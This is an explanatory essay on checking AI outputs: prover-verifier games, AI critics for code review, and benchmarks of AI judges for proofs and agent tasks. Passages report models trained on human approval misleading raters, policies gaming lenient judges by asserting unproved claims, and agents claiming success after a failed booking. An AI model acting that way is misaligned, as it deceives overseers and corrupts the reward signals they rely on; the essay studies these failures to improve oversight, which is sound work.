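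The game also needs an answer key to label the verifier's training data and to decide which solutions earn the prover a reward. In a variant, the prover was rewarded just for convincing the verifier, which is closer to what a developer can do on an open problem. The verifier still became somewhat harder to fool, but in the same flawed pilot, readers did not get significantly better at judging the solutions. Kirchner and colleagues hope that readability learned on problems with known answers will carry over to problems without them, but they did not test this.

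A limit of 45 seconds is short even for grade-school maths. It makes differences in clarity easy to measure, but we can learn little from it about a mathematician who can spend a week on a proof.

### What readability costs

The readable policy got 60% of answers right, against 80% for the one trained only for correctness, according to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026). Researchers call this loss the legibility tax. One likely cause is that the prover had to work out the answer and present it in the same text, whereas a person would use scrap paper first and then write a clean copy.

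Kim and Lee trained two separate models, a solver and a translator. The solver learns only to get the right answer. The translator rewrites the solution so that a small verifier can check it, and must keep the same answer. It gets more reward for a more convincing version if the answer is right, but loses reward for an especially convincing version if the answer is wrong.

The solver got 57.0% of a set of grade-school problems right and the translated solutions got 56.9%, so translation lost almost no accuracy. A prover trained by a method like the original one got 22.3%. Kim and Lee point out that this prover could not reason before writing its solution, which may have lowered its score. They used a small model from 2023 and did not test human readers, though they noticed that the translations became shorter and better structured.

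Current models already separate solving a problem from writing up the solution to some extent, because their private chain of thought comes first. When the written solution leaves out what decided the answer, reading the chain of thought may not help much. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) asked 80 people which steps in a model's reasoning text had influenced which others. They got 29% right, where guessing would have got 25%, and nobody reached 50%. Even when a large majority agreed on an answer, it was right only 40% of the time. But the task was to work out how the model reached its answer, and a reader can fail at that and still find an invalid step in the argument.

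Newer work supports the finding that training for correctness alone harms readability, but the effect looks smaller. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), this kind of training again produced the least readable reasoning, which a language model scored 2.1 points below the starting model's on a scale where the averages were above 90. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) tests, also without human readers, whether a weaker model can pick up a stronger model's reasoning partway through and finish it. It is therefore less clear how hard people find current models' solutions than how hard other models find them.

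### AI critics for code reviewers

Another approach helps the reader without changing the answer. In OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), people found flaws in summaries much more often when they saw a model's critiques. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to code with CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that quotes parts of a program and comments on what is wrong with them.

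Training a critic requires knowing which of its complaints are right, so the team planted the errors. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They also checked that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. Then they ranked several critiques of the altered code without knowing who or what had written them. The team trained a reward model to predict these rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train the critic to score well on the reward model.

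For comparison, other contractors reviewed code without AI help. They had a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per review. At that pace, reviewing one answer to each of DeepSeek's 17,503 proof problems would take about 14,600 hours, or seven years of full-time work.

Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. For natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made by itself and a person had already caught, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a contractor's in 63% of comparisons. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' results mainly to shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. They accept that some people could outperform the models, but these contractors came from the same pool that supplied ChatGPT's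 training labels.

The critics also raised many more false alarms than people did. In one example, a program was supposed to open only files inside a folder called /safedir. The code checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir", so it would also accept a file in /safedir2. CriticGPT caught this security flaw. In the same review, it also criticized the program for opening files only for reading, although the task didn't require anything else.

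A critic that lists more complaints catches more real bugs but also reports more that don't exist. The team could adjust this balance by generating many critiques and choosing among them with a bonus for length, but they did not know which balance would produce the best training data. Missing a bug in training means rewarding a bad answer, and reporting a false one means penalising a good answer.

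Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft wrote better reviews than contractors working alone. Raters preferred their reviews in 60% of comparisons, no better than the 63% for CriticGPT by itself. These human-model teams were no more thorough than CriticGPT, but they raised fewer false alarms than it did, and fewer than it raised at any setting that was equally thorough. Contractors often deleted the model's comments and less often added their own. They mainly helped by removing bad complaints, much like the meta-verification step in DeepSeek's loop.

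Written critiques also found errors that a score alone missed. The team trained classifiers to predict only whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, the critics caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. This supports asking a judge to name the fault, since a person can then check the line.

The planted bugs, however, were more severe on average than natural ones and harder for people to find. CriticGPT also learned not to mention some kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs. Raters often disagreed about which of two critiques was better unless they had a description of a known bug to refer to. The programs were short, and a critic could point to most of the bugs in a single place. McAleese and colleagues did not test whether AI-assisted reviews lead to a better policy, because that would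 have required running the whole training process several times.

### When the help fails

The team also ran the critic on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated flawless, most of them not about code. When the critic reported a problem, a person rechecked the answer with the critique in hand, and in 24% of these cases found a fault that substantially lowered the rating. When a second person rechecked answers rated flawless without a critique, they gave a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. However, the critic had selected the answers in the first group, so some of the difference may come from that selection rather than from any help the critique gave the person.

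The critics didn't significantly help contractors judge solutions to hard programming-contest problems. Contractors saw one program that passed all the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to choose between them without running either. McAleese and colleagues suspect the critic didn't help much because it got only one attempt at each program, while the team had to generate many solutions to find problems hard enough for the test. They used an early critic without the search over many critiques, so a current model with more attempts might well do better. Still, the same imbalance can arise on research problems if a developer generates thousands of attempts and does little to check the one that looks best.

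Bad help can also make evaluators less accurate. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that trainers sometimes mislabelled answers after seeing bugs the critic had invented. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies of human judges with AI assistance and concludes that people are hard to help when they can see the output of a system that is usually but not always right. A judge who always agrees with such a system will usually be right but will miss all of its errors.

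Training a model to win people's approval carries a related risk. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that such training made people accept wrong answers more often, by 24.1 percentage points on reading questions and 18.3 on programs. This result is now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code had cut the stories behind the reading questions so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and that the reward model had not seen the stories.

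Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three training set-ups with full stories and a newer model. The policy's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. It also disappeared when they used the newer model with the shortened stories, so the missing text may not be the whole explanation. They did not repeat the tests with people, and they agree that training on human approval gives a model some incentive to mislead. But the size of the original effect is no longer a good estimate of what ordinary training would produce.

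### A shrinking supply of capable experts

These experiments depend on finding people who can still spot the models' mistakes. In 2025 the technology news site The Information reported that a linguistics expert who helps train OpenAI's models could come up with three or four tasks a week that o3 failed, but only one or two that its successor, GPT-5, failed. This is one person's account of one field, but developers have released stronger models since then, so finding such people has probably become harder.

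If the expert's pay stays the same, each such task now costs roughly twice as much. The remaining tasks may also be unusual, and so a poor sample of the work people want done. An expert who can no longer stump a model may still be able to mark its answers, but the programming-contest test suggests that marking gets harder too. With enough attempts, even a 2024 model produced wrong programs that contractors struggled to tell from right ones.

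Developers can give experts AI help, as with CriticGPT, or replace most of their marking with an automatic procedure, as DeepSeek did. Both approaches make the labels less independent of the models they are supposed to correct. McAleese and colleagues warn that AI critics may remove some human biases but introduce new ones, and that consistent biases in the labels could make training worse.

Another option is to ask each expert only to rule out a wrong answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses such labels for tasks that are beyond any single expert. For example, in a difficult case with five possible diagnoses, a cardiologist may not know which is right but can say that it isn't the heart condition. If the excluded diagnosis is equally likely to be any of the four wrong ones, a model with accuracy a will choose it with probability (1 − a)/4. A model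 that chooses the excluded diagnosis in 5% of cases therefore has an estimated accuracy of 1 − 4 × 0.05, or 80%.

This estimate needs nearly five times as many cases to be as precise as one from ordinary labels. The labels are even weaker as a reward for individual answers, because each one exposes a wrong diagnosis only a quarter of the time.

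## Tests of AI judges against expert marks on mathematical proofs

Expert marks are expensive, but researchers can reuse them. Experts mark a set of proofs once, and any number of AI judges then mark the same proofs. A judge does better on the test the closer its marks are to the experts' marks. Researchers can repeat the test cheaply whenever a new model comes out.

### Measuring agreement

When experts mark proofs only as right or wrong, the main measures of a judge are the share of right proofs it accepts (a) and the share of wrong proofs it rejects (b). Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2ab/(a + b), which is low if either share is low. A judge that accepts every proof gets a balanced F1 of 0, even though its plain accuracy would be 80% on a set where 80% of the proofs are right.

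First-error F1 also requires the judge to name the first wrong step in a flawed solution and to report no error in a sound one. The score is the harmonic mean of the judge's success rates on the two kinds of solution. A judge that finds the first error in 60% of flawed solutions and reports no error in 90% of sound ones scores 0.72.

Markers at mathematical olympiads give each proof 0 to 7 points, and researchers often use quadratic weighted kappa to measure how closely a judge's marks agree with an expert's on such a scale. They square the difference between the two marks on each proof, so a disagreement of 6 points counts 36 times as much as a disagreement of 1, and then average the squares. They also calculate the average expected if the judge had given the same marks in random order. Kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the actual average to the random one, so if the actual average is 2 and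 the random one is 8, kappa is 0.75. It is 1 when the marks are identical and about 0 when they agree no better than marks in random order.

Experts don't always agree with each other on marks. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites about 90.4% agreement between experts on right-or-wrong marks in the Open Proof Corpus, a large study of AI-written proofs. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025), 41% of the solutions were each marked by several experts on a scale from 0 to 7, and those experts were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

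### Planted errors in olympiad solutions

Ospanov and colleagues took reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted errors such as logical gaps, misapplied theorems and wrong constructions. Each error should reduce the mark by a certain number of points under the marking scheme. This produced 48 solutions, a few of them without errors. Two experts marked the solutions independently, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.76. Their marks were identical for 58% of the solutions and within one point for 85%.

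Twenty models then marked the solutions using the reference solution and marking scheme, and 14 also marked them without either. None reached 0.76. The best, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, got 0.69 with this material when the researchers averaged 16 readings. The best result without it was 0.53. Ospanov and colleagues compare these figures with 0.70, a minimum recommended in guidance on automated scoring in education.

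The difference between 0.69 and 0.76 could easily be chance, since the test covered only 48 solutions to six problems. The ranking of the models also looks noisy, since Gemini 2.5 Flash got 0.68 and the newer Gemini 3 Pro only 0.49. The gap is wider on another measure, where no model's marks were within one point of the experts' for more than 73% of the solutions.

Most of the judges gave marks that were too high. Gemini 3 Pro gave about 1.4 points too many on average, and the excess was largest for the weakest solutions, at about 2.6 points. Group-relative training would cancel out a uniform excess but not this one, which narrows the gap between good and bad proofs because perfect proofs already have the maximum of 7 points.

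Taking the most common mark from 16 readings was as generous as using a single mark, because Gemini 3 Pro gave 38 of the 48 solutions the same mark every time. The researchers had set the models to produce little random variation, which probably made the readings more alike.

One solution shows how the excess arises. It defines a graph wrongly at the start, which makes its later use of a theorem about graphs meaningless, and the expert mark is 0. Gemini 3 Pro took off points for the definition but gave full credit for the later steps, as if they didn't depend on it. Its marks for this solution averaged 5.25.

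Ospanov and colleagues got better results by treating the eight possible marks as competing hypotheses. Their method, MABGrader, works as follows:

1. The model writes the strongest case it can for each mark from 0 to 7.
2. The same model, now acting as a referee, rates how fair a case is on a five-point scale.
3. An algorithm spends 16 such ratings mainly on marks whose cases have done well so far or have had few ratings.
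4. The mark with the best record wins, and a tie goes to the lower mark.

For the solution with the broken graph, the case for 0 was that a valid theorem applied to an invalid graph earns no marks, and the method chose 0. Over the whole set, kappa rose from 0.45 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.30 to 0.57 for Qwen3.5-27B. Gemini 3 Pro's average excess fell from 1.4 points to 0.3. Giving every case five ratings, 40 in all, raised Qwen3.5-27B's kappa almost as much (to 0.56), so the algorithm mainly saves computing, and most of the gain comes from making the model argue for marks it would not have chosen.

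DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained almost nothing, going from 0.64 to 0.66. It was already stricter than the experts, so the method probably works mostly by correcting leniency. The tie rule helps correct leniency. In one solution with an algebra error, the referee gave top ratings both to the argument for a 7, which treated the error as a typing slip, and to the argument for a 5, which treated it as a gap in the proof. The result matched the experts' mark of 5 only because of the tie rule. The method overcorrected Qwen3.5-27B, which went from 1.8 points too generous to 1.0 too strict. The method might therefore help less on a set where most of the proofs are good.

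### Missed errors in university-level proofs

*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on harder mathematics. Its verification half has 888 AI-written proofs for problems from undergraduate courses, doctoral exams and similar sources. Experts read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors from those that a small correction would fix. A judge has to classify each proof as valid or invalid and explain why. Another model then compares the explanation with the expert's analysis. This model agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time.

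| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for a sound reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% |

GPT-5.5 has the highest balanced F1 (76.0) when only the judges' verdicts are scored, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro has the highest (65.1) when their reasons are scored too. GPT-5.5 rejected about 18% of the invalid proofs without correctly explaining what was wrong with them. In training, such a rejection still lowers the reward of a bad proof, but the criticism would mislead a model that used it to revise the proof. The rejection is also weak evidence that the judge would catch the same error elsewhere. DeepSeek added meta-verification to its training loop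 to address this problem.

Kong and colleagues sorted the errors in the proofs into four main kinds:

- Strategy errors, where the proof misreads the problem or sets out to prove the wrong thing.
- Assumption errors, where it relies on an unsupported premise or misapplies a theorem.
- Reasoning errors, such as unjustified leaps, circular arguments, false claims and miscalculations.
- Structural errors, where the argument is incomplete or refers wrongly to an earlier step.

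GPT-5.5 accepted 112 invalid proofs, missing mostly reasoning errors (74) and structural errors (25). These counts depend partly on how common each kind of error is in the set, so they don't establish which kind is hardest to spot. GPT-5.5 also rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, for example by treating a customary omission or a harmless choice of notation as an error. A smaller model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, rejected only 17 valid proofs but accepted 251 invalid ones.

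Skill at writing proofs only partly carries over to judging them. On 31 problems that appear in both halves of the benchmark, models that wrote better proofs also tended to reject more of the invalid proofs they judged (rank correlation 0.78 across 11 models). The rank correlation between proof writing and balanced F1 was only 0.21, because some of the models that wrote the best proofs also rejected many valid ones.

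These figures overstate how often judges would fail on an ordinary batch of proofs, because Kong and colleagues made the test hard. They had Intern-S2-Preview-35B judge each proof several times and kept only those on which its verdicts differed.

But other tests at this level also found lenient judges. For *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours marking AI-written proofs for 272 university-level problems. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, while Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%. Claude Opus 4.5's marks were up to 0.18 too high on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

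In *LemmaBench* (2026), mathematicians reviewed 44 research-level proofs that an AI judge had accepted. They upheld between 67% and 83% of them. The judge also tended to reject proofs over imprecision that wouldn't matter to a mathematician.

### Finding the faulty step

The benchmark ProcessBench (Zheng et al., 2025) tests whether a judge can find the earliest error in a step-by-step solution. Its usual measure is first-error F1. Labelling only the first error saves time, because the expert can stop reading there.

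Kong and colleagues argue that labelling only the first error works badly for long proofs, because AI-written proofs often contain a minor slip before the error that matters. Suppose a proof has a harmless wrong sign in line 3 and assumes its own conclusion in line 20. An expert who stops at line 3 never labels the fatal error, and a judge that correctly identifies line 20 is marked wrong. Kong and colleagues therefore label the recoverable errors and the first fatal one separately.

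Hard2Verify, a later step-level benchmark, uses 200 solutions that strong models wrote for recent contest problems. The newer AdvancedMathBench has a stricter score that also requires the judge to find the right error. On that score, even the best judge in July correctly explained the failure of only 56% of the invalid proofs, so locating errors in advanced proofs is still far from solved. This figure can't be compared directly with ProcessBench scores because it isn't a first-error F1.

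### Rejecting a proof if any reading finds a fault

If judges mostly fail by missing errors, one remedy is to have a judge read each proof several times and reject it if any reading turns up a fault. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, call this pessimistic verification. Suppose a judge has a 30% chance of spotting a certain error on each reading, independently of the other readings. A majority vote over eight readings would usually miss the error, but the judge would spot it at least once 94% of the time.

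In the simplest version, the judge reads the whole proof several times. In a progressive version, it reads the whole proof once, then each half, then each quarter, and stops once it finds a fault. With three levels this takes at most seven readings, and the judge focuses on only a few lines in each of the later ones.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 solutions to olympiad problems. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, built the set from expert marks they collected while developing Google's olympiad system. It has roughly equal numbers of correct, almost correct, partly correct and incorrect solutions. Huang and colleagues counted a solution as right only if it had received all 7 points.

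With GPT-5-mini as the judge, the progressive version cut the share of wrong proofs accepted from about 34% with a single reading to 18%, but raised the share of right proofs rejected from 8% to 15%. Majority voting made almost no difference. If only one proof in ten were right, about two thirds of the proofs the progressive version accepted would still be wrong, compared with about 77% after a single reading.

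On a subset of 300 solutions, the progressive version, which looks closely at short passages, reached a balanced F1 of 0.85 and cost 1.4 cents per proof, compared with 0.6 cents for one reading. Reading the whole proof 12 times reached 0.87 but cost 7.1 cents, about five times as much as the progressive version.

Kong and colleagues also used the simple version, with a judge they had trained on expert marks. In a test on only 94 proofs, going from one reading to eight cut the share of invalid proofs accepted from 23% to 15%, while the share of valid proofs accepted fell only from 81.4% to 79.4%. If the readings had been independent, fewer than one invalid proof in 100,000 would have passed all eight, but only 19% of valid proofs would have passed. The readings clearly agree most of the time, which limits both the benefit and the harm of adding more.

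Mistakes by the experts may explain some of the pessimistic judge's apparent errors on sound proofs. Huang and colleagues examined cases where it rejected a proof that the experts had marked as correct. With Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, 8 of 10 rejections identified a critical error that the experts had missed. With GPT-5, 9 of 20 did, and another 9 identified minor errors. With the much weaker Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 rejections made no sense.

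The reviewers read the judge's complaint before deciding, so it may have swayed them, as false bug reports did some of OpenAI's contractors. But if the reviewers were right even half the time, IMO-GradingBench can no longer measure the strongest judges accurately, because a judge that repeats the experts' oversights would score higher than one that corrects them.

### Marking schemes, varied prompts and stronger models

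Ma and colleagues made the most direct comparison of what helps an AI judge. They had six models mark 435 AI-written solutions to 145 contest problems, giving them different material to mark with. The table shows the average gap between each model's marks and the experts', in points out of 7.

| Judge | No extra material | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
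| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The marking scheme helped every model more than the reference solution did, and adding the reference solution to the scheme improved only o3. A marking scheme can also make up for a weaker model, since DeepSeek-R1's marks with the scheme were closer to the experts' than GPT-5's were without it. Combining several readings helped much less, improving the best result from 0.96 to 0.93.

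Part of the scheme's advantage comes from how Ma and colleagues set up the test. The experts marked with the same schemes, so a judge given a scheme can see which steps the experts rewarded and by how much. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the schemes from the reference solutions, so they also contain much of what a reference would add. Open problems have neither a reference solution nor a marking scheme based on one.

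Ospanov and colleagues found that this material can make weaker judges worse. Experts gave one geometry solution 2 out of 7. Without the material, Kimi K2.5 found four structural errors and gave an average mark of 1.94. With it, the model gave 7 in all 16 readings. The marking scheme awards points for proving that a certain point is the centre of a circle, and the model gave those points although the solution only asserted this. Ospanov and colleagues explain that weaker models go through the scheme line by line, looking for the expected words in the solution, and don't account for an early error when marking the steps that depend on it.

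Giving GPT-4o both the reference solution and the marking scheme cut its average error from 3.0 points to 2.2 in the test by Ma and colleagues, but raised it from 2.1 to 3.1 in the test by Ospanov and colleagues. The most likely reason for the difference is that Ospanov and colleagues made their faulty solutions by editing reference solutions, so the faulty ones follow the scheme's outline even where the mathematics is wrong.

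*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a stronger model is worth the cost. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of wrong proofs rejected, ranged from 76.6% for the small Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The wording of the prompt could matter more than the choice of model. A strict step-by-step prompt lowered GPT-5.2's result by 27.3%, mainly because it led the model to reject correct proofs.

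The smaller models did worse mostly because they accepted flawed proofs. Sometimes they repeated the faulty step and approved it, and sometimes they supplied a missing argument and credited the proof with it. One of the study's prompts makes use of this second tendency by having the model repair the proof and reject it if the repair was more than trivial.

With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the strictest single prompt found 108 of 140 errors, while a set of 12 prompts found nearly all of them. Many of these prompts also rejected good proofs, so in the final version by Naik and colleagues, the judge reads each proof 12 times, using eight different prompts, and the proof is accepted if it passes at least eight of these readings. On the proofs from Ma and colleagues, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's score from 75.5% to 85.2%, above GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with ordinary prompts.

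Training the judge on expert marks can help even more. Kong and colleagues started from Intern-S2-Preview-35B, which had a balanced F1 of 61.5 on their 94 test proofs. Training with about 2,000 expert annotations and some repaired proofs raised this to 79.1 with one reading and 82.1 with the eight-reading rule. GPT-5.5 scored 70.6 on the same proofs.

The studies use different proofs and measures, so any ranking of these remedies is rough. Where a marking scheme exists, giving it to a capable judge brings the largest gain. For unsolved problems, extra readings are worthwhile if they use different prompts, examine different passages or if any one of them is enough to reject a proof. A majority vote over identical readings adds little. A stronger model mainly helps by catching more errors, but a smaller one can make up much of the difference with specialised prompts or training.

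### What changes when the proofs are written for the judge

In all of these tests, the proofs came from models that hadn't been trained to earn high marks from the judge under test, whereas a policy in training is rewarded for earning them. This difference matters because a judge's accuracy depends heavily on which proofs it marks. With a reference solution and marking scheme, Qwen3.5-9B reached a kappa of 0.70 on the naturally occurring errors in the set by Ma and colleagues, but only 0.02 on the solutions with planted errors.

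The planted errors are closer to what a policy might learn to write, because they appear in proofs that otherwise look like full-mark solutions. But the people who planted them weren't targeting a particular judge's weaknesses, and a policy trained against a judge could learn to write proofs that fool that judge more reliably.

An overall error rate also doesn't show whether a policy can exploit the errors. The readings by Kimi K2.5 suggest that one way to exploit them is to name the expected theorems in the expected order and assert the difficult claims without proving them. A fixed test can uncover such a weakness, but it can't show whether a policy would happen to write such proofs often enough for training to reinforce them.

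Proofs can also change without reward hacking. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) warns that judges may become less reliable as future models develop new styles of writing proofs. A test set of proofs from older models would not reveal this decline.

Ma and colleagues also had their best judge choose among 16 proofs of each problem. The chosen proofs averaged 4.14 points out of 7, compared with 4.62 when choosing by the experts' marks and 2.48 when using a simple right-or-wrong judge. Choosing the top-scoring proof favours any that the judge overrates, so this result is better evidence than the judge's average error that the judge could serve as a reward. But the model that wrote the proofs was not trained on these choices. Training involves thousands of them in succession, and each changes what the model writes next.

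## Tests of AI judges outside mathematics, with and without outside evidence

A proof contains almost everything a judge needs to check it, but a medical answer, a market report or an AI agent's flight booking can fail because of an error or omission in text that reads well. Tests in these fields therefore vary what the judge can see: the answer alone, the reasoning, experts' criteria, or evidence the judge finds with tools.

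### The answer alone or the full reasoning

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares judging with and without the reasoning in contest mathematics, programming, graduate-level science and instruction following, where an answer has to meet explicit requirements such as a word limit. The researchers trained nine versions of a small model (4 billion parameters) in different ways and had each version judge its own answers, first from the final answer alone and then with the full chain of thought. The table shows the judging scores of three versions.

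| Field | Before reinforcement learning: answer only | Full reasoning | Trained on tool use: answer only | Full reasoning | Trained on all fields: answer only | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 72.9 | 91.8 | 76.7 | 95.3 | 86.7 | 86.2 |
| Programming | 84.4 | 95.7 | 91.6 | 99.4 | 72.3 | 76.1 |
| Science | 48.3 | 73.4 | 55.1 | 81.1 | 55.9 | 42.6 |
| Instruction following | 81.6 | 72.3 | 85.1 | 88.5 | 80.5 | 27.5 |

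Seeing the reasoning helped all nine versions in programming, eight in mathematics and seven in science. The science questions depend on facts as well as logic, so reasoning can help a judge outside mathematics too. But in instruction following, seeing the reasoning lowered the scores of eight versions.

The researchers attribute this drop to what they call an intent-execution gap. A model may write in its reasoning that it will give exactly three bullet points and then give four. A judge that reads the plan may give credit for it, overlook the fourth bullet point and accept the wrong answer.

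But that can't be the main cause of the lowest score in the table. The version trained on all fields met the requirements in 93.5% of its answers, so accepting every wrong answer would lower its score by only 6.5 points. If the judging score is the share of correct verdicts on the same answers, a score of 27.5 means this version rejected most of its right answers. Long reasoning may have confused such a small judge.

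Versions that solved more problems also tended to judge better from the answer alone (correlation 0.63) but worse from the full reasoning (−0.53). The first correlation may partly come from the set-up, since a model that gets 80% of problems right can score 80 as a judge by accepting all its own answers. The second suggests a risk in using a copy of the policy as its judge, because training could make the policy better at solving problems but worse at checking arguments. However, nine small models marking their own work are weak evidence for this, and the version trained on tool use was the best judge of full reasoning, with an average of 91.1.

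For now, it seems sensible to show a judge the reasoning when the answer depends on a chain of steps, and only the finished output when the task is to meet a formal requirement. For a word limit, counting the words with a program is even better.

### How a judge with tools works

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines an Agent-as-a-Judge as a judge that bases its verdict on the results of explicit checks. At least one check must obtain evidence, test a particular point or reconsider a judgement in light of another check. A judge that takes a majority vote over eight identical readings doesn't qualify. DeepSeek's meta-verification probably qualifies, even without outside tools, because it uses one model's findings to reassess another's.

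Suppose an AI-written summary recommends a drug dose and cites a treatment guideline. A judge with a search tool could work like this:

1. It plans its checks, for example whether the guideline exists and whether the dose matches it.
2. It searches for the guideline and opens it.
3. It records what it finds. If the guideline has a newer edition, it adds a search for that edition to its plan.
4. When it has enough evidence or reaches its limit on checks, it gives a verdict based on its notes.

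You et al. write s_t for the judge's notes at step t, a_t for the check it chooses and o_t for the result. A rule u then updates the notes, s_(t+1) = u(s_t, a_t, o_t), and the verdict depends on the final notes. The order of checks can be fixed in advance or change with the findings.

The survey also compares five such judges on three benchmarks that test whether a judge can pick which of two answers people prefer, and finds uneven gains. That is unsurprising, because searching or running code helps only when the verdict depends on something the judge can't learn by reading the text. You and colleagues describe two such cases: facts the judge doesn't know, and a computer system's state when the text doesn't fully record it.

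### Agents that report success

An AI agent's account of its own work can hide a failure. For example, a customer-service agent may verify the customer's identity, explain its plan and end with a polite confirmation, even though the booking system returned an error. When a judge passes such an attempt, researchers call it over-crediting.

In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) measured how often an AI judge passes failed attempts on τ-bench, where a program compares the final customer database with the correct one. A judge with a general rubric read the transcripts and passed 17.3% of the failed attempts. The team then had a model revise the rubric repeatedly, using attempts with known outcomes, and chose the version whose verdicts best matched those outcomes. With that rubric, the judge passed 11.5% of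 the failed attempts.

This is a reduction of a third, though the paper describes it as roughly half. It comes from only three attempts and could easily be chance (p = 0.248), and the same small model served as agent and judge. The study is more useful for its description of the problem than as evidence for the remedy. A judge with a rubric can look for error messages in a transcript, but the rubric can't reveal a failure that isn't recorded there.

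A judge with access to the system an AI agent used can check the agent's work directly. For *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 516 recorded attempts by agents at 155 tasks that involved web searches, files, databases and office software. For all but the web searches, they replayed each agent's actions so that a judge with tools could inspect the result. For the web searches, the judge could look up the agent's claims online.

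Their measure is the standard F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of accepted attempts that had succeeded) and recall (the share of successful attempts that the judge accepted). The table gives it as a percentage.

| Task | GPT-5-mini, reading only | With tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, reading only | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad web search | 60.8 | 65.9 | 63.7 | 72.5 |
| Deep web search | 68.4 | 75.7 | 62.9 | 82.1 |
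| Files | 60.4 | 67.5 | 60.3 | 72.6 |
| Databases | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 72.7 |
| PowerPoint | 45.1 | 76.3 | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| Word | 48.4 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 78.6 |
| Excel | 64.4 | 81.9 | 70.1 | 79.7 |
| Average | 59.0 | 72.4 | 64.5 | 77.3 |

Tools raised both averages by about 13 points. The gains were largest for PowerPoint with both models, probably because a log of clicks and keystrokes contains little information about the finished slide.

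Even the scores with tools are less impressive than they look, because a judge that accepted every attempt would have an F1 of 67 if half the attempts in a set succeeded. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, more than GPT-5-mini scored with them, so a stronger model can sometimes make up for the lack of tools.

More reasoning didn't reliably help a judge with tools. GPT-5-mini scored 72.4 at low effort, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high, while DeepSeek-V3.2 did about as well with its reasoning mode off as on. Allowing more rounds of tool use did help, most of all when the limit was low. This suggests that a lack of evidence held the judges back more than a lack of reasoning.

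Outside evidence costs more than having the judge read the answer again. Shi and colleagues gave tools to only two models in their main comparison because of their budget. Each attempt at an office task also needed its own cloud machine. Developers can't always replay an agent's actions in a live system. Quinn and colleagues point out that nobody should issue a real refund just to grade an agent. A judge might still be able to read the customer's record without changing it.

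### Verdicts from running code

A Python interpreter takes far fewer resources to run than a copy of a computer system. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) built a reward model called ReVeR from two small models. One writes a rubric from the instruction alone, and the other marks each answer separately, using up to three short Python programs to check whatever code can check.

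The rubric contains hard rules, such as a word limit, and principles, such as clear writing. An answer gets 1 or 0 for each hard rule and a mark from 0 to 100 for each principle. Its total score is

number of hard rules met + (average mark for the principles) / 101.

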